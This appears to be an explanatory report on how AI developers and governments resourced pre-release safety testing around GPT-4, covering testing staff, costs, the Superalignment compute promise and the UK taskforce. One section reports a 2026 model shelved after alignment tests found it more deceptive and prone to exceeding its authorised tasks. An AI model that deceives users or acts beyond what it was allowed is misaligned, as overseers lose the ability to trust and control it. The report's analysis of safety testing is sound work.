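Effective computing power counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. A developer that finds a way to get the same performance from half the computation has doubled its effective computing power.

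Under either document, a tester who asked what a model had to achieve before release, as Labenz had, could have read the company's written policy. Staff could also cite a written commitment when they argued for a delay. But each company had written its own rule, judged its own results and could revise the text. OpenAI's leaders made the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, although the directors could overrule them. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the rule itself now allowed for the kind of competitive pressure that had existed in early 2023.

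The framework's first important test was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal found that OpenAI had squeezed the testing into one week. Some employees thought the company had not properly followed its new process and complained that it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and its representative said the team responsible for the framework had the full support of top executives. Having a written rule evidently did not guarantee testers enough time to find problems that would justify using it.

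### GPT-6.1 Astra

No developer is known to have shelved a major model in early 2023 because of how it behaved in tests. OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

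The evidence is stronger than for Anthropic's delay, because a named official gave a specific test result as the reason, shortly before a planned launch. But the explanation comes from the company itself, and a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company may have had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision.

In early 2023 OpenAI could hardly have shelved a model on these grounds, because it had few alignment evaluations that could have produced such a result. The delay was fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI said that month that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

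## Staff, computing power and the comparison with governments

A safety test can delay a release only if someone has the staff and computing power to run it. No developer published a full account of either for early 2023. The best evidence about staff is the credits list in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which names employees under dozens of headings.

### The credits for GPT-4

| Heading in the credits | People named |
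|---|---|
| OpenAI adversarial testers | 62 |
| Model safety | 26 |
| Safety and policy evaluations | 24 |
| Non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security red teaming | 1 |
| Outside testers, in the acknowledgements | 41 |

OpenAI listed 64 names under adversarial testers, but two people appear twice. Some people also appear under more than one heading, so the four staff figures add up to 113 but cover only 82 people. Seven of them are on all three long lists.

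Eighty-two people would have been 22% to 27% of the company, depending on which January headcount is right, but that was not the size of OpenAI's testing team. Of the 62 adversarial testers, 45 appear on neither of the other long lists, and many had quite different jobs. Two worked in system administration, one helped allocate computing power, and another was in charge of the systems that run the model for customers. The credits don't list hours, so someone who spent an afternoon trying to break GPT-4 may have the same credit as someone who did it for months.

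The model safety list mixes people who tested the model with people who trained it, including the overall leader of the reinforcement learning work. The 24 people listed under safety and policy evaluations are probably the closest match for a testing team, although several had other duties. OpenAI named only eight people as leaders of this kind of work: one for expert red teaming, two for safety evaluations, two for the system card, and three for narrower subjects such as image safety, privacy and economic effects. I estimate from these lists that the core testing team had perhaps ten to thirty people, but nothing in the credits confirms this.

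OpenAI credits only one member of its staff, Sarah Shoker, with red teaming on weapons proliferation and national security. It credits 16 with "novel capability discovery", nine of whom were also security engineers. The credits suggest that OpenAI had much more in-house expertise on cyberattacks than on weapons, which helps to explain why it depended so heavily on outsiders for chemistry and biology.

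The credits also leave some people out. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's safety teams without naming anyone, and it did not list the contractors who ranked GPT-4's answers. It named 41 of the "more than 50" outside experts, so at least ten are missing. Some of those may be from ARC's team, since neither Beth Barnes nor Paul Christiano is listed. One of the 41 is also credited, alongside OpenAI's own staff, with evaluating the model's economic impact, so the division between insiders and outsiders was not completely clear.

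### Estimates for Anthropic and DeepMind

There is no reliable figure for how many people at Anthropic or DeepMind were testing models for danger in March 2023. The closest estimates count alignment researchers, many of whom never test a product, and the most detailed ones date from 2021.

Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-writes the annual State of AI report, gave several of these estimates in an April 2023 essay for the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He wrote that in 2021, 2% of DeepMind's staff worked on alignment, compared with about 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic. Hogarth owned a small stake in Anthropic, which had the highest share of the three.

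If alignment researchers still made up 7% of OpenAI's staff in January 2023, the company had 21 to 26 of them. The GPT-4 credits list 82 people who had some part in safety work. Both definitions are reasonable, but the second gives a figure three to four times as large.

The same calculation for Anthropic gives 67 of the 160 employees it had in July 2023. That is probably too high, because a company that starts as a group of researchers has to hire many people who aren't researchers once it has a product to sell. DeepMind published no headcount that could be used with the 2% figure.

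Estimates for the whole field also vary. State of AI (2021) counted fewer than 50 researchers working full-time on safety at the major laboratories. Hogarth's essay gave the figure from that year's research as fewer than 100, as did State of AI (2022), which estimated that the number had since reached 300. The number may really have tripled in a year, but a broader definition of safety research, or of a large laboratory, could explain much of the increase.

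Descriptions of particular projects are a better guide to how many people did this work. Six people ran Anthropic's crowdworker experiment, one employee was leading its work on extreme threats in autumn 2023, and ten people from Google DeepMind helped write the extreme-risks paper. These numbers are small, but none covers everyone at either company who did such work.

### What it cost to run a test

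None of the three companies is known to have published how much computing power it used for testing, but OpenAI published prices that give a rough idea of what a test cost.

At its launch, the standard version of GPT-4 cost customers $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of answer. Suppose a tester sends the model 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and gets answers of the same length:

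- The prompts come to 50 million tokens, which cost $1,500.
- The answers also come to 50 million tokens, which cost $3,000.

The total is $4,500, or about 0.001% of what OpenAI had projected it would spend on computing and data in 2022. The price may have been above or below OpenAI's real cost, but the test would have been cheap for any of these companies even at ten times the total.

An expert who spent one minute reading each answer would need about 1,670 hours to read 100,000 answers. At the $100 an hour that OpenAI paid most of its outside testers, that would cost $167,000, or 37 times as much as running the prompts. Those 1,670 hours are also more than three-quarters of the highest estimate of the total time that OpenAI's outside experts worked on GPT-4. This is why the developers put so much effort into classifiers and other automatic graders, and why they asked far fewer questions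 on subjects that only an expert could grade.

Tests of agents cost more per run, because the model rereads the record of its work before every action. A run of 100 actions would cost about $19 if the model read 6,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each action. At that rate, all 48 runs in ARC's follow-up study would have cost less than $1,000. Paying the researchers who supervised the agents surely cost far more.

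Before 14 March 2023, nobody could buy access to GPT-4 at these prices without OpenAI's permission, and ARC could not fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning a model of that size also takes engineers who know the developer's systems, and even an ordinary public test of bias had taken one of Anthropic's best engineers a week to set up. Access, expert time and fine-tuning were therefore scarcer than the computing power needed to run prompts.

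Some safety research needs a lot of computing power because researchers have to train large models as well as question them. OpenAI's best-known safety promise concerned this kind of research.

### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, nearly four months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over the next four years.

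The problem was how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI did not expect people to be able to judge a superintelligent system's answers reliably. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on a much greater scale. One part of the plan was a test in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods detected them.

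But OpenAI also said that this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. The 20% was not a budget for testing products before release, and it can't be used to work out how much computing power the testers of GPT-4 had.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it would add later. If OpenAI had spread that amount evenly over four years, the team would have received 5% of the July 2023 total each year. If the company's total had then doubled, the same yearly amount would have been 2.5% of the new total.

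*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but these sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%, so the team did not know whether to expect equal amounts each year or most of it in the fourth year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

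Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

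OpenAI later described the promise differently. At the end of July 2024, it told five US senators who had asked about its safety practices that it still intended to keep the promise, as NDTV (2024) reported. Altman wrote the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement gives this some support, because OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were supposed to work on superintelligence, and the announcement treated the safety of current models as separate. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could apparently count ordinary product testing towards the 20%.

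There is strong evidence that the team did not get what it had been led to expect. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the promise as worded, because the four years do not end until July 2027 and the company never published a way of measuring its progress. A percentage is of little use for judging a developer's capacity without a total, a schedule and a definition of what counts.

### How the companies became the standard

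The companies' testing soon became part of the debate about regulation. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, his written statement to a subcommittee in May 2023, Altman (2023) presented GPT-4 as an example of how OpenAI made its models safe. He cited more than six months of testing and improvement, outside red teamers and the trials by ARC. He suggested that the government consider licensing or registering the most capable models, whose developers would have to test them internally and externally before release and publish the results.

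Altman also told the senators that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI prohibited. Even at that rate, 100,000 such requests could produce up to 1,000 prohibited answers, and the figure is a poor guide to how often jailbreaks work. He accurately called ARC's trials preliminary but did not mention in that passage that ARC had never had access to the final model. The senators had no government laboratory that could assess how much these points mattered.

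A licensing system would also have needed officials able to judge the test results. NIST had a voluntary framework, but Altman said that OpenAI was still researching how to apply it to models like its own.

On 21 July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments did not specify how many people should test a model, for how long or with what access. There was no government standard, so the most obvious comparison for new efforts was what the companies had already done.

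In June 2023 the British government put Hogarth in charge of a new AI taskforce, two months after he had complained in his essay that only private companies had access to unrestricted base models. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) aimed to give government researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It wanted a neutral body to test models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework".

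When Hogarth joined the taskforce, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher who specialised in the most advanced AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April, so the department probably had no such specialist when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March.

This count covers a single department and leaves out the intelligence agencies, which do not usually publish such figures. Hogarth also had a reason to stress how little he had started with. Still, he was counting one person on his own staff, which is much easier than counting the alignment researchers at a large company.

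Money was part of the difficulty. The UK government had announced £100 million for the taskforce, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. That was about $125 million, less than a third of what OpenAI had projected for computing and data in 2022 alone. Hiring AI researchers was even harder. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted the taskforce as saying that their pay had "ballooned", and that the leading companies also attracted them with prestige and the chance to learn.

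The table compares the developers in early 2023 with the two governments over all of that year. A blank means there is no good public evidence, not that the organisation had nothing.

| Resource | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and DeepMind | US government | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | 82 people credited, many only partly involved | | | | One specialist in the department in June |
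| Outside experts | More than 50 | Biosecurity experts, over 150 hours by July | | | 11 partner organisations by October |
| Time before release | Over six months, including safety training | A few months of customer trials | Six weeks between announcing Bard and opening it | No guaranteed period | No guaranteed period |
| Computing power | Microsoft's cloud | Google's cloud | Google's own chips | | National facility in preparation |
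| Unrestricted versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Companies had promised "deep" access |
| Authority to delay a release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No specific power | No specific power |

The six resources leave out expertise in weapons and intelligence. Both governments employed specialists in these fields whose knowledge the companies could not easily hire, and some of that knowledge was secret. The taskforce's advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. OpenAI had less of this expertise, with one employee credited for national security red teaming. The governments mainly lacked the right to see a language model before its release and people who could apply the specialists' knowledge to it.

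### How the British team grew

The taskforce initially relied on outside experts, many of whom had already worked with the developers. ARC Evals became a partner, and Christiano joined the advisory board. Dan Hendrycks, one of the outside testers of GPT-4, brought in his Center for AI Safety. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex, headed the cybersecurity work at another partner, Trail of Bits. This built a team quickly, but it made the government's testing less independent of the companies' methods than it might have seemed.

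The taskforce measured its growth by its staff's combined years of experience with the most advanced AI. The total rose from three years in June to more than 50 in September, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 at the end of October. This sounds more impressive than a headcount, since ten people with five years each would total 50.

In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By early 2024, after almost eight months of work, it had begun testing models for harmful capabilities before their release. A few months later, the institute reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers, slightly more than the number of people OpenAI had credited with safety and policy evaluations of GPT-4. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on the GPT-4 system card.

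The United States took longer to get access to models. In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was still working on an agreement to give the American AI Safety Institute early access to its next major model.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, was still testing models before release in 2026.
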